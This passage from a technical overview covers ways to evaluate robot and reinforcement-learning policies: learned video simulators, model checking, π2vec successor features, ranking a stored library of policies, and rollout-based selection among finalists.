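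By July 2026, *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) was simulating 30-second episodes. For eight policies, the simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-world results, and the correlation rose with the number of episodes. The 4,186 simulated episodes took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about 1.4 minutes each.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, for six policies. However, its simulator received each policy's whole sequence of actions instead of letting the policy react to the simulated video. This tests the simulator's physics, which is easier than evaluating a policy that has never run.

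High correlations are also easier to reach when the policies differ greatly. *PrimeSim* (2026) tests eight policies with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0% in a conventional simulator. The learned simulator ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to separate good policies from bad ones, but not to choose between two that differ by a point or two. Another learned simulator in the same test underestimated the three best policies' success rates by 12 to 18 points.

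A simulator can overestimate or underestimate a policy's performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain one cause of such overestimates. Recorded robot data consist mostly of successes, so a simulator may show an object rising with the gripper after the gripper has missed it. They altered recorded actions to provoke failures, then trained their simulator against a model that detects implausible video. The share of test videos with faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

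A simulator can produce realistic video and still get the outcome wrong. Ma and colleagues found that small errors accumulate over long episodes until they change the outcome. Some standard video measures even correlated negatively with human ratings of how well simulators reproduced real outcomes. The correlation for background stability was −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background.

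Learned simulators, like return predictors, may be less reliable on unfamiliar policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

### Exact calculation

If the environment's probabilities are known and the number of states is manageable, the matrix formula from the first section gives the expected return without estimation. Model checking applies the same idea to requirements such as "with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches the goal without a collision".

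*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) applies model checking to small policy networks whose weights a language model has written. Starting from the initial state, the software computes the policy's action in every state it can reach and builds the resulting Markov chain. It then computes the probability of meeting the requirement, up to a small numerical error. The calculation includes failures that rollouts easily miss, such as one that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

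After a repair, one of the policies chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states in a dataset but no longer met a requirement about its fuel reserve. The language model corrected the weights after one round of feedback from the model checker. The checker's guarantee holds only for the model it checks, so a robot with worn brakes may still collide.

### Describing policies by where they lead

A return predictor can also use logged data to represent policies. Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *π2vec*, describe a policy by the situations it is likely to bring about. They start with a function φ that turns each logged step into a list of features, in their case from a pretrained image network. For each policy π, they train a second network ψ to predict the discounted sum of all future features, by minimising

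L = E‖ψ(s, a) − [φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, π(s′))]‖²

This is FQE with features in place of rewards, and the outputs of ψ are called successor features. Their average over a fixed set of logged states represents the policy, and a linear model predicts the return from this average.

In the two-state environment, if φ only marks the current state, the successor features are the discounted time spent in each state. With both starting states equally likely, they are (3.43, 1.57) for the half-and-half policy and (1.91, 3.09) for the always-first policy. The always-first policy spends more time in the good state, but these features leave out the penalty for trying to get there.

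Scarpellini and colleagues compared this representation with a list of the policy's actions in the same logged states. That list is a fingerprint without learned probing states. For each task, the table shows results on held-out policies for the image network with the highest rank correlation. Regret is given as a fraction of the range of returns.

| Task | Correlation, actions | Correlation, π2vec | Regret, actions | Regret, π2vec |
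|---|---|---|---|---|
| stacking blocks, real robot | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| inserting a gear, real robot | −0.55 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| inserting a gear, simulated | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

π2vec's clear gain is on the real gear task. Each task had only 12 or 18 policies, split into three groups for testing, so the figures are uncertain. A different image network was best in each task, and picking the best one after seeing the results makes π2vec look somewhat better than it would in practice.

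The log's coverage made a large difference. On simulated manipulation tasks, Scarpellini and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with 1,000 episodes from a trained policy. With one of their feature sets, the average rank correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.47.

π2vec also estimated returns on an assembly task without any measured returns, by fitting a linear model of the reward. Across three camera views, it ranked policies better than FQE, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.56 against −0.25 to 0.13. But its return estimates were much worse, with errors up to eight times the range of returns.

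### Ranking a library of stored policies

*Lever* ranks stored policies using successor features, which summarise each policy's behaviour and are computed as in π2vec. A user describes a task in words, and the system splits it into subtasks, retrieves stored policies with matching descriptions and predicts their returns with decision trees. If no single policy fits, it combines several by adding their action values.

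The researchers also ran every available policy on the new task to see how good the selected ones were. When only immediate rewards counted (γ = 0), the selected policies came close to the best available policy and sometimes matched policies trained from scratch. Results were worse with γ = 0.99, partly because adding up action values does not account for how a combined policy's later steps will differ.

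Limited log coverage restricts the system more than it restricts π2vec. The system can combine action values only for state–action pairs that appear in the logs of all the selected policies, so if one log lacks a useful move, no ranking method can recover it. Some of its evaluations of combined policies also require the environment's dynamics. In a deterministic grid world with known dynamics, one simulated episode from each start would give the exact return, so a predictor is hardly necessary.

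### Choosing a method for three tasks

A return predictor is a good choice for screening many candidates if there is already a set of policies from the same population with measured returns. If there isn't, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) can use existing logs, and a learned simulator suits policies that act on camera images. If the environment is a fast simulator and there are only a few hundred candidates, running them all is simpler.

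Running several of the top candidates is safer than relying on the first, whatever the method. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes regret@k, which compares the best policy in the set with the best of the k ranked highest. In the earlier five-policy example, Predictor B has a regret@1 of 20 but a regret@2 of zero. With 1,000 candidates, running only the top 50 for 20 episodes each takes 1,000 episodes instead of the 20,000 needed to run them all. It is also worth running a few randomly chosen rejects to estimate how good the discarded policies are.

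Choosing among a few finalists calls for rollouts. The finalists have similar returns, and they were selected for high predictions, so those predictions are probably too high. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability takes about 63 episodes per policy, and a 5-point difference takes about 250. Starting every policy from the same set of states can reduce these numbers. If two policies' returns from the same start have a correlation of 0.5, half as many episodes are enough. For a physical robot, testing in a learned simulator first can eliminate the clearly weaker finalists.

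Before a policy is approved for use, it needs evidence from the conditions it will run in. A predicted return is not enough, even with a narrow conformal interval, because a policy with a good expected return can still have rare disastrous failures. If a reliable model of the environment exists, model checking should come first, followed by trials that test the model's assumptions. Otherwise, the policy has to run for enough episodes to detect failures at the rate that matters.

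When trials could hurt someone, a learned simulator can help find the dangerous cases to test. The Gemini Robotics Team searched for such cases by adding hazards to images of ordinary scenes. In one simulated episode, a robot told to close a laptop closed it while scissors were still lying on it. The team then rebuilt the scene with real props, and the real robot made the same mistake.
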